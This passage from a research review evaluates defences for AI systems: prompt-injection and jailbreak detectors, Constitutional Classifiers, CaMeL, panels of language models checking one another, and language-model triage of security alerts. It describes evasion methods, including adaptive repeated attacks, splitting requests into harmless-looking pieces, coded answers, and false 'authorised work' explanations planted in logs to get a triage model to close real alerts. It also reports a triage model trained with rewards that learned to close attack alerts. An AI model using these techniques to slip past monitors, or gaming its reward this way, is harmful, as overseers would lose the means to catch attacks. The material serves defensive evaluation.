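Other detectors check whether the model's answer stays the same after small changes. One runs the network about 30 times, each time with a different random part switched off, and measures how much the outputs vary. The label should stay the same every time for an ordinary photograph but may change for an altered one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes MELON, which applies a similar idea to agents. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise what the agent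 has read. If the agent tries to send the same email both times, the instruction to send it probably came from the documents and not from the user.

A classifier trained on labelled examples of harmless and manipulated inputs is fast and cheap to run, but it depends on the examples somebody collected. The alternative is to ask a general-purpose language model whether a document contains hidden instructions. This needs no training but costs more to run, and an attacker can also write text to mislead the model, for example by planting a false explanation in a log.

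### Ten detectors for altered images

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples. They considered attackers who did not know about the detector, attackers who knew the detection method but had no access to the trained detector, and attackers who knew everything.

Several detectors failed even when the attacker did not know about them. Their designers had tested them against fast, crude attacks, and Carlini and Wagner used a stronger one. A detector that uses the output of the network's inner layers caught 99% of the crude attacks on CIFAR-10. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

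None of the ten detectors withstood attackers who knew everything about the classifier and the detector. They searched for an image that would fool both. On CIFAR-10, they could always find one that looked the same as the original to a person. Detectors that used a second neural network to check the first were the least effective.

The randomised network did best. It caught 60% of the images from the first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed against it. This made it look more robust than it was, because the attack had a mathematical flaw. Once they fixed the flaw, the attack fooled the detector 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the corrected attack needed alterations about five times as large as before, though these were still too small to see.

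Another detector relied on the borders of images in one dataset of handwritten digits, which are nearly always blank. Attacks disturb those blank pixels. The resulting change had looked like a basic difference between natural and altered images, but it disappeared on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers should attack the detector itself, use the strongest attacks available, test on more than one simple dataset and report recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. Tramèr's later theorem gave another reason to distrust detectors that seem to succeed easily. Carlini and Wagner's advice has since become standard. *Learning to Verify* (2026) says that a credible evaluation should attack each detector directly and show that the attack was not simply weak. *GraphRectify* (2026) ends its evaluation with attacks that target the classifier and the detector together.

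### Prompt-injection detectors on fixed sets of attacks

A prompt-injection detector has to distinguish an attacker's commands from harmless instructions in ordinary text, such as "press the reset button". *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compared public detectors on the kind of text that a retrieval system passes to a language model. Prompt-Guard-86M, Meta's small classifier built for this purpose, caught 90% of malicious passages but also flagged 69% of harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 1B, a general safety filter, did about as well as chance. A classifier from the company ProtectAI did much better. The paper's own approach gives a small language model both the passage and the user's question, which helps it recognise instructions that belong in the answer. Recall rose to about 99%, and the false-positive rate was less than half that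 of ProtectAI's classifier.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test using attacks from live websites. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Perplexity, started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read. They replaced private details, left the hidden commands unchanged, and made a clean copy of each page without the command. This gave 38,675 pairs, 32,187 of them with injections found on real sites. The clean copies stop a detector from scoring well just by learning which subjects or layouts are common among attacked pages.

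Chen and colleagues asked 16 language models to judge the 9,175 pairs set aside for testing. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 score of the 16 but flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged about 4% of them but missed a fifth of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard, a 0.8-billion-parameter model the researchers trained on the remaining pairs, beat all 16. It costs about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

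The table also includes the classifier from *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026). Some of the rates follow from other figures in the papers.

| Detector | Material | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI classifier | Retrieved text | 89% | 7% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | Retrieved text | 90% | 69% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Retrieved text | 44% | 46% |
| DeBERTa-v3 classifier | Prompts, including new attack types | 66% | About 6% |
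| GPT-6 Astra | Web pages (HTML) | 97% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Web pages (HTML) | About 80% | 4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Web pages (HTML) | 98% | 1.4% |

If one web page in 1,000 carried an injection, about 0.7% of GPT-6 Astra's alerts and about 7% of BrowseSafe-Guard's would be real. A browser agent that refused one harmless page in seven would also quickly annoy its users. For this reason, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues that researchers should compare detectors at settings with few false positives rather than by overall accuracy.

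The web-page results probably overstate how well the detectors work. A page from a live site entered the dataset only if the agent's classifier or a list of 25 text patterns flagged it and at least four of six votes from three language models then confirmed that it contained an attack. The test is therefore likely to lack injections that language models tend to miss. GPT-5.5 was both a voter and one of the models tested. The classifier and patterns flagged about 1.09 million distinct pages, and the voters confirmed an injection in only 5.3% of them.

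BrowseSafe-Guard also had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much such familiarity can matter. Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, trained classifiers on the internal activity of language models, using 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, a malicious prompt outscored a harmless one 99.6% of the time. The figure fell to 91.2% when each dataset was left out of training in turn and used for testing. Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can get the right answer by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

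In the DeBERTa-v3 experiment, the classifier caught 533 of 811 attacks. In repeated runs, every attack it missed was of a type absent from its training data. Adding those types helped more than using more training data or a larger model. A trained classifier therefore shares some of the weakness of signatures, which are written to match known attacks.

### Poisoned documents in a retrieval store

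An attacker can also plant a document that contains no commands, such as a page that gives the wrong temperature for storing insulin. The false statement is then the only thing a detector can find.

*RAGuard* (2026) tested a text classifier on pairs of genuine and poisoned passages. On NQ, a set of questions with matching passages, it caught only 22% to 23% of the poisoned passages, many of which were subtle rewrites of the genuine text, and wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine ones. On another collection, BEIR, it caught 47% to 49% of poisoned passages but wrongly flagged about a quarter of genuine ones. People may not do much better. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten annotators with experience in language research flagged 14.7% of poisoned documents designed to read naturally, compared with 56.7% of those from an earlier attack. The study was too small to show that such documents are indistinguishable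 from harmless ones.

Measuring a document's effect on the model works better than examining its wording. TRACE, the detector in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), estimates which words in the retrieved text most influence the answer, and can often recover the answer the attacker wanted. At its most sensitive setting, it caught more than 90% of attacks on nearly all the models tested. A more balanced setting caught more than 80%, and with the best model it caught over 90% with a false-positive rate just above 10%. That rate may be tolerable when the assistant can drop a document because several others answer the same question, but it is less so when only one document has the answer. True documents also influence answers, so a method like this will probably always flag some of them.

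### Attackers who adapt

All of these tests used attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, instead took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and adapted their attacks to each one. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

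Four of the 12 defences were stand-alone detectors. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against the ProtectAI detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. MELON, which uses two runs, failed to stop 76% of attacks that took no account of how it works and 95% of those that did.

ProtectAI's detector caught 89% of attacks in one study, but more than 90% of attacks beat it in another. These results are compatible because recall is measured on single attempts, and an adaptive attacker makes many. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past a detector, an attacker making 22 attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they may need fewer attempts.

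The automated attackers in this study had advantages that many real attackers lack, including plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, access to the score each attempt received. But more than 500 people with less information took part in an online contest, and together they broke every defence they tried. Nasr and colleagues also found that stacking several detectors did not solve the problem, though they still regard detectors as useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

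Chen and colleagues found a similar gap when they attacked browser agents directly, with no separate detector. Injections from their dataset, replayed unchanged, achieved the attacker's goal in only 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts and revise the injection after each failure, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against five other models. A low success rate on recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

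In the same study, in about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, it also flagged the page when asked separately whether it contained an attack. A separate check by the same model could therefore have stopped many of these attacks. However, the figure pools 15 models, some of which flag so many harmless pages that their warnings are of little use.

### Constitutional Classifiers

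The best results for trained detectors come from a narrower task. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model generated example requests and answers for each subject, and the researchers made more by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. They then trained one classifier to judge requests and another to judge answers. The answer classifier rescores the answer after every token and stops it once the score crosses a threshold.

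The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a prototype to answer ten such questions, and none found a single method that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for commercial use. An improved version, trained only on chemical weapons, cut the success rate of a prepared set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was larger for questions about chemistry.

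Those attacks were not adapted to the improved version, and later testing of a similar system found vulnerabilities. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. In each, an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in reasonable detail, and in four it got answers to all eight. Some attackers split a request into pieces that looked harmless, and others had the model answer in coded language. Two such disguises cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74% to 32% and 49%, so an attacker who gets past the classifier may get a worse answer.

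The successor reads each answer together with the request that produced it, which makes coded language easier to spot. A probe, a very simple classifier, first reads the model's internal activity while it writes, which takes almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores to make a final decision. The pair outperformed two ordinary classifiers because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the larger classifier's.

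In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system would have refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% to computing costs and that its refusal rate is 87% lower than the original's. Much of that drop seems to come from tuning rather than the new design, since Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073%.

Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and no universal jailbreak. This is the lowest rate of any version, but one vulnerability is too few for a firm comparison. At the older system's rate, the same number of attempts would find about four on average, but would find one or none about 12% of the time.

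Attackers outside the paid programme have done better. With substantial effort, experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced what it believed to be the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attacker needed to see only whether the system had blocked each input. In June, according to Willison (2026), Anthropic was still saying that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of its Claude Mythos model. But a jailbreak does not have to be universal to have serious consequences. That month the US government issued a directive to suspend access to two of Anthropic's models over a jailbreak that the company described as potential and "narrow".

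These classifiers probably do better than general prompt-injection detectors because they have a narrower task, which Sommer and Paxson recommended for anomaly detection. Few harmless conversations resemble a request for help with a nerve agent, but many harmless web pages contain instructions. Anthropic can also inspect the internals of the model it protects and keep attackers from obtaining the classifiers.

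### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Some researchers think it is better to assume that injections will get through and design systems where they can do little harm. The best-known example is CaMeL, a 2025 design whose authors include Carlini and Tramèr, who had both spent years breaking detectors. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works. A privileged language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot use tools. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where every piece of data came from, and checks each action against a set of rules.

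Suppose a user asks an assistant to look up how to store insulin and email the answer to a colleague. The privileged model plans to find a page, extract the advice and send it to the address the user gave. If the page contains a command to send the user's medical notes to a stranger, the command may affect the quarantined model's output, but that model cannot send anything. If the page tries to replace the colleague's address with another, the interpreter detects that the new address came from an untrusted page and blocks the email. Rewording the command does not help the attacker, because the protection does not depend on recognising it.

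*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test environment for agents, with "comparable task performance". CaMeL is likely to lose more usefulness on tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. If a user says "do whatever my landlord's email asks", the agent cannot complete the plan until it has read the untrusted email. The system then has to refuse, ask the user to approve each step or relax its rules. Somebody also has to write rules for every tool, and a rule that is too loose will let data out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the plans use a restricted form of Python, and that some features of the language make it difficult to give strong guarantees about the flow of information. It presents CaMeL as a complement to filters and other defences.

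Detection is still needed for attacks that involve no forbidden action. CaMeL would pass on false advice about insulin from a web page, because the user asked for what the page says. Chen and colleagues found that adapted attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 41% of the time when the goal was only to change its answer, and 8% when the goal was to change something in an application. Design rules mainly address the second kind of attack, which was already less likely to succeed. They also don't stop jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user, because CaMeL treats the user's instructions as trusted.

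Safeguards that can be broken may still slow attackers down. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every leading system it tested, but that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. That increase would deter many casual attackers but not a determined group.

Attempts also leave records if they have to go through the provider's own service. Testers needed 198,000 attempts to find one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's newest classifiers. A customer who triggered even a small fraction of that number of blocks would stand out, and a pattern spread across many accounts might too. If anyone can download a detector, attackers can practise on their own copy without the provider seeing their attempts.

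## Experiments in which one model checks another

Most detectors used alone fail against an attacker who keeps trying, so a company might add a second model to check the first. How much this helps depends on whether the two models miss the same attacks and whether the second can raise alerts or only close them.

### What a second detector adds

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and the company raises an alert if either of them flags something. An attack then gets through only if both miss it. If *p* is the share of attacks that each detector misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

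p² + ρp(1 − p)

The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the detectors always miss the same attacks. Here, 1% of attacks get past both detectors if their errors are independent, but 5.5% do if the correlation is 0.5.

| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% |

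Accuracy can matter more than independence. Two detectors that each miss 5% of attacks, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, together miss fewer attacks than two that each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.25.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use a general version of this formula for models with different error rates in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They point out that two models can never share more errors than the better one makes. If one detector misses 10% of attacks and the other 5%, then 0.5% of attacks will get past both if their errors are independent, and up to 5% if they are not. A buyer who knows only the two miss rates cannot tell where in this range the pair will fall.

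If either of two detectors can raise an alert, analysts receive the false alarms of both, so companies often have the second model close the first one's false alarms instead. This can save analysts a lot of time, but the second model cannot find attacks that the first missed, and any real attack whose alert it closes is missed too. If the first model catches 90% of attacks and the second wrongly closes the alerts for 10% of those, recall falls to 81%.

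### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different developers. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since two accurate models would give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

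Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overrated the models that were less accurate than the grader, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured similarity as

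(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what one would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more alike their mistakes were.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate when the same questions came with multiple-choice options. The researchers acknowledge that they found a correlation and did not show that similarity causes the higher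 marks.

The models in both studies are now old, but experiments from 2026 found the same pattern in newer ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

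9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, a panel of a thousand models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and many of the items are ambiguous, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on a different task with clearer answers.

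Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations. Neither voting nor choosing the best model for each problem could have solved those 17, though the exact rate is uncertain because there were so few cases.

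None of these experiments tested models on attacks, and the results could be worse there. Unlike a fixed set of quiz questions, an attacker can keep looking for an attack that gets past both checkers. There is little direct evidence from security. In a code-review test described in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), all the models, including one specialised for security, failed on some of the same samples. The paper argues for specialised models, however, so its account of general models' failures may be biased. Evaluators also found in 2026 that newer AI models were becoming harder to monitor.

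### What mixing model families changes

A common suggestion is to take the second model from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, which judged whether claims were true. The researchers used probes to extract each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

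The benefit is so small because, by the formula, about half of the joint errors would have occurred even if the models had erred independently, and the lower correlation removed only part of the rest. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn more from testing particular pairs than from checking who made the models.

Kohli also found that judges' errors were almost as correlated across model families as within them, with average correlations of about 0.39 and 0.44. Each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different families. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth only 1.9 independent votes, fewer than the full panel was worth.

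Chen found that when the models in each group were equally good, a mixed group did better than one whose models made more similar errors. But a company that adds a weaker model for variety may make the group worse overall. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports that many combinations did worse than their best member in tests of prompt-attack detection.

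Giving the checkers different kinds of information may help more, as Anthropic did successfully when it paired a probe, which reads a model's internals, with a text classifier. But two probes do not necessarily make independent errors. When Gorbett and colleagues used probes for both checkers, the errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers. The probes shared fewer errors only because they were more accurate.

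A company rarely learns which attacks its detectors missed, so it cannot easily measure this correlation. Gorbett and colleagues partly solved this problem by asking each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must have made a shared error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset and how they compared the models. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. The researchers did not test it on security alerts.

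### A simulated company with 35 log sources

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a chain of detectors with a language model at the end. The study, published in November, simulates a company modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The company has 200 people using 343 devices, and 23 services running on 166 machines. Its 35 log sources, including laptops, login systems, databases and running programs, record about 415,000 events a day.

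Canale planted 26 types of attack, including stolen sessions, insiders abusing emergency privileges, and theft of model weights or user data. Eight types leave traces in more than one layer of the company's systems. The simulation also contains harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups and engineers using emergency access during a real incident. Canale judged each method mainly by its recall when limited to ten false alarms a day.

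| Method | False alarms a day | Recall | Recall within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Sequence model | 14,000 | 58% | 4% |
| Isolation forest | 270 | 36% | 3% |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Tuned rules | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Tuned signals combined for each person, device or service | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| Tuned signals combined and linked across systems | 19 | 71% | 71% |

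Signatures had the highest overall recall but were useless within the budget, because harmless events triggered them thousands of times a day. Tuning made a large difference by suppressing rules that kept firing on the same harmless activity.

So did the way of combining signals. Canale calculated risk scores with noisy-OR but first reduced the weight of signals from rules that fire often:

weight = score ÷ (1 + firings per day ÷ 10)

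A signal with a score of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.07 if the rule fires 100 times a day. Without tuned rules, this weighting raised recall within the budget from 10% to 49%. An attacker could presumably exploit it by triggering a rule many times before the real attack, but Canale did not test this.

The last row of the table adds links between systems. Suppose someone steals an engineer's session, uses it to obtain a credential for the company's servers, and starts a job that reads private data. The laptop, the engineer, the credential and the job each have a slightly raised risk score in a different log. The software connects identities that appear together in events and passes 40% of each signal's weight to the neighbouring identities. It doesn't pass weight through hubs with more than 150 neighbours, because that would raise almost everyone's score.

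Canale ran the same signals with and without these links. With at most ten false alarms a day, the links raised recall from 62% to 81% on attacks that crossed layers, but only from 63% to 66% on attacks confined to one layer. Nothing else differed between the two runs, so this is some of the best evidence in the report so far that combining sources helps. The links depend on accurate ownership records. Without the list of which device belongs to whom, combining signals produced 64% more false alarms.

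The budget figures slightly overstate performance because Canale set each threshold knowing which alerts were real. When Canale fixed the thresholds on three simulated worlds and applied them to seven others, the linked system kept its 71% recall but averaged 10.9 false alarms a day, exceeding ten in three of the seven worlds. Growth was a bigger problem, as another combined system's recall within the same budget fell from 62% to 32% when the company became ten times larger.

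### Letting a language model close alerts

Some companies, including Hugging Face, already use language models to triage alerts. In Canale's version, the model receives an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and some context, such as the person's role and usual hours. It returns a verdict and a confidence level. If the verdict is "harmless" and the confidence is at least 0.7, the system closes the alert and no analyst sees it.

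In a two-day test with 73 attacks, the simpler system, which combines signals without tuned rules or links, detected 39 attacks and raised about 33 false alarms a day. Triage by Gemini 4 cut the false alarms to 3.3 a day, and triage by a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, cut them to 2.7, a reduction of about 90% in each case. But Gemini 4 left 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31%) with no open alert, and flash-lite left 17 (44%). Recall across all 73 attacks therefore fell from 53% to 37% with Gemini 4 and to 30% with flash-lite.

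A simpler method would have done about as well. If the company had kept only the alerts with the highest risk scores, setting the cutoff to allow up to ten false alarms a day, it would have detected 41% of the attacks. That is more than it still detected after either model filtered the alerts, though with about three times as many false alarms. A team considering triage by a language model should make this comparison before paying for it.

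The models read real traces of an attack and judged them harmless. They did not invent evidence, as every event they cited was among those they had received. Flash-lite's recall fell further, to 21%, when Canale withheld the information about people's roles and habits. When Gemini 4 could search the logs itself, it missed 9 attacks instead of 12, but nearly three times as many false alarms reached analysts.

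Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to do triage and tested it on types of attack absent from its training. After one round of ordinary training on correct verdicts, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about these attacks. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good verdicts, raised that figure in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%. A second round of ordinary training cut it to 13%.

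The reward may explain this. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert for review earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it was a false alarm. If the chance of an attack is *q*, closing the alert earns 1 − 2*q* on average and review earns 0.5*q*, so closing earns more whenever *q* is below 40%. Few security teams would want to close an alert with a 35% chance of being an attack. But when Canale made the penalty for closing an attack five times larger, one run improved and another did not, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

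### False explanations in the logs

Attackers write some of the text that a triage model reads, such as the names of their programs or the reasons they give for requesting access. Canale first put direct commands to the model in these fields, and they almost never worked. An adaptive attack, in which another language model wrote the text, received only the triage model's verdict, and tried again, did much better. The successful texts gave plausible but false explanations that presented the activity as routine, authorised work, and they contained no commands.

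Flash-lite closed 19 of the 46 test cases without seeing a false explanation. False explanations made it close 22% of the remaining cases at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 was much harder to mislead. It closed 4 of 28 cases without a false explanation, and false explanations made it close 17% of the rest at the first attempt and no more within four attempts.

Telling a model to treat log entries as data, as Canale's instructions did, offers little protection here, because a false explanation can still mislead a model that treats it as data. The model needs a way to check the explanation, such as looking up whether the authorisation exists. Probing was risky for the attacker, since the triage model called the case malicious in more than 80% of attempts.

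### A fixed policy for what the model may close

Canale remedied this by limiting the model's authority with rules it cannot change. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its isolated environment, go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model receives only the remaining alerts and can close one only if it classifies it as harmless with a confidence of at least 0.9. This version also used the tuned and linked detectors.

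On the first three simulated worlds, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, a recall of 61%. Analysts would see 102 of these regardless of Gemini 4's output, but whether they saw the other 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and lost none of the 25. It closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but each of those attacks had at least one other alert that stayed open.

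Canale then generated three new worlds without changing the system. The detectors found 128 attacks, of which 23 depended on the model, and the model lost four of those 23. Recall was 57%, with the same 5.8 false alarms a day. The perfect result on the first worlds was probably partly luck. Across all six worlds, the model lost 4 of the 48 attacks that depended on it, or about 8%. At that rate, it would lose none of the 25 in the first worlds about 11% of the time.

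The policy accounts for only part of the improvement over unrestricted triage, and the better detectors account for more. When Canale kept those detectors but removed the limits on what the model could close, the model lost four attacks on the first three worlds. Keeping the limits prevented those losses but added 2.5 false alarms a day. On one world, 37% of attacks remained detected when Gemini 4 triaged the simpler system's alerts without the policy, compared with 67% in the full system. Both had 3.3 false alarms a day. Linking signals tends to raise several alerts for each attack, so one mistaken closure rarely hides the attack completely.

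This redundancy also helped against false explanations. The adaptive attacker tried to hide seven of the attacks that depended on the model's verdict and failed each time. It got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert in two cases, but each attack had another alert that contained no text from the attacker. Seven attacks are too few to show that the system would withstand a determined opponent.

The system did far worse on new kinds of attack. Canale had written ten of the 26 attack types after tuning the rules. On the first three worlds, the full system detected 14 of 81 attacks of these types (17%), compared with 113 of 128 (88%) for the types that existed during tuning. The 67 missed attacks of the new types never raised an alert, so Gemini 4, which only reviews alerts, could not have caught them.

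Some of the missed attacks copied large amounts of data from databases and left traces in only one log. A new baseline for each user, table and hour of the day caught 29 of 39 such attacks in another set of simulated worlds, without adding false alarms. Canale wrote this baseline after seeing the gap, so the result shows that these attacks were detectable, but not that the system would detect an unfamiliar type.

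### From the simulation to real logs

Canale alone designed the simulated company, its attacks and the detectors, and had earlier published an essay proposing the kind of system being tested. Canale lists the study's weaknesses and has published the code, but nobody else appears to have repeated the work. The simulated company also has logs for every layer and reliable tables connecting people to their devices and programs. Real companies have gaps in both, so the gains from linking signals are probably close to a best case.

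Attacks are also common in the simulation, at about 49 a day in the triage experiments. If a real company suffered one attack a month and the system kept its 61% recall and 5.8 false alarms a day, analysts would see about 285 false alarms for each attack the system caught.

Canale's results on outside data were much weaker. On the simulated CERT dataset, combining signals caught about half as many insiders as behaviour baselines alone, with roughly one-fiftieth of the false alarms. On real login records from LANL, Canale's systems raised only one alert that found red-team activity within a budget of 100 false alarms a day, and it covered 19 of the 169 attack cases. LANL's data came from one log, without the tables that connect identities, so the software had nothing to link. On real records from a single computer in a US defence research exercise, linking found all three labelled attacks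 but raised 109 false alarms a day, and no method found any of the attacks within a budget of ten false alarms a day. Nobody has tried the full system in a company with good records, so its performance there is unknown.

### Changing how the model reaches a verdict

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) also found that language models close too many real alerts, and it tested a different remedy. The researchers gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario and let them search the surrounding logs. They compared five common ways of organising an agent's work. All five missed at least 40% of the alerts that came from the attack, and the worst missed 70%.

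The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that no attack had occurred. When their searches returned no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts, although an agent may find nothing because it searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own verdict lowered accuracy. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

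Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several agents. One plans the investigation and commits to a verdict, another runs the searches, and a third, which took no part in the reasoning, challenges the verdict. A fourth weighs both sides, can order more searches, and needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. This arrangement missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other five approaches. All six approaches used the same underlying model, so the improvement came from how the agents divided the work, not from mixing model families.

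The test was easier than these numbers suggest. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and in this sample those rules never fired on harmless activity. Passing on every alert from these two rules and no others would have caught 98% of attack alerts with no false alarms, better than the four agents did. The agents did not have this information, so the comparison between ways of working is still useful. But the researchers designed their arrangement after studying failures on the same alerts, so it may do less well on a different attack.

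*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports strong triage results for leading models in simpler setups, tested on sets of 100 and 35 alerts. Half of the alerts in the larger set were real attacks, a far higher share than most analysts see. The smaller set contained only five real attacks, too few to measure recall.

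## Records from deployed systems: how AI companies find misuse

Most of the experiments so far used staged attacks, but AI companies face real attackers. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on customers it caught misusing its models, and Google and Anthropic publish similar ones. These reports are good evidence of which signals expose misuse, but they reveal little about how much goes unnoticed.

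### What a provider can watch

A provider can run a classifier on every request and answer, as Anthropic does with its Constitutional Classifiers. Google also uses classifiers for its Gemini models, builds protections into the models themselves, and disables malicious accounts. But a classifier that checks one exchange at a time cannot detect that a thousand other customers have just made the same request.

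*Clio* (2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to find patterns across conversations. A language model writes a short description of what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out names and other personal details. The software groups similar descriptions and summarises each group. Staff can learn what people do in millions of conversations without reading them. A thousand accounts requesting fake hotel reviews might form one conspicuous group, even if each request looked like ordinary copywriting.

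A lone attacker would be much harder to find this way, because Clio removes small groups of conversations to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of those protections, gives the example of removing groups with fewer than 50 conversations.

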